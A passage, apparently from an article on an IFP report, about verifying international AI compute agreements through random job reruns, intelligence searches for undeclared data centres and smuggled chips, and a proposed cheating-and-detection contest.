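Rerunning jobs is more promising. If an operator lied about 100 of a data centre's jobs and inspectors reran a random 1% of all its jobs, they would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of the false ones. The chance would be 95% with 300 false jobs, but only about 10% with 10. Rerunning jobs would therefore work better for enforcing a limit on large projects, which need many jobs, than for enforcing a ban on small experiments.

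Every method that works inside a data centre depends on knowing that the data centre exists. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, and an official list could leave out that many. Tracking new American chips would not find these, and China would have to let someone count the chips Huawei makes. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power, as they already do for nuclear material. Hawks should support this readily, since they want to know about Chinese data centres with or without an agreement, though they may be less supportive when China asks to count American ones.

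Barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, by what IFP calls an optimistic measure. IFP proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters of chips, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. Until technical verification works, IFP says, governments that want a reliable agreement would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.
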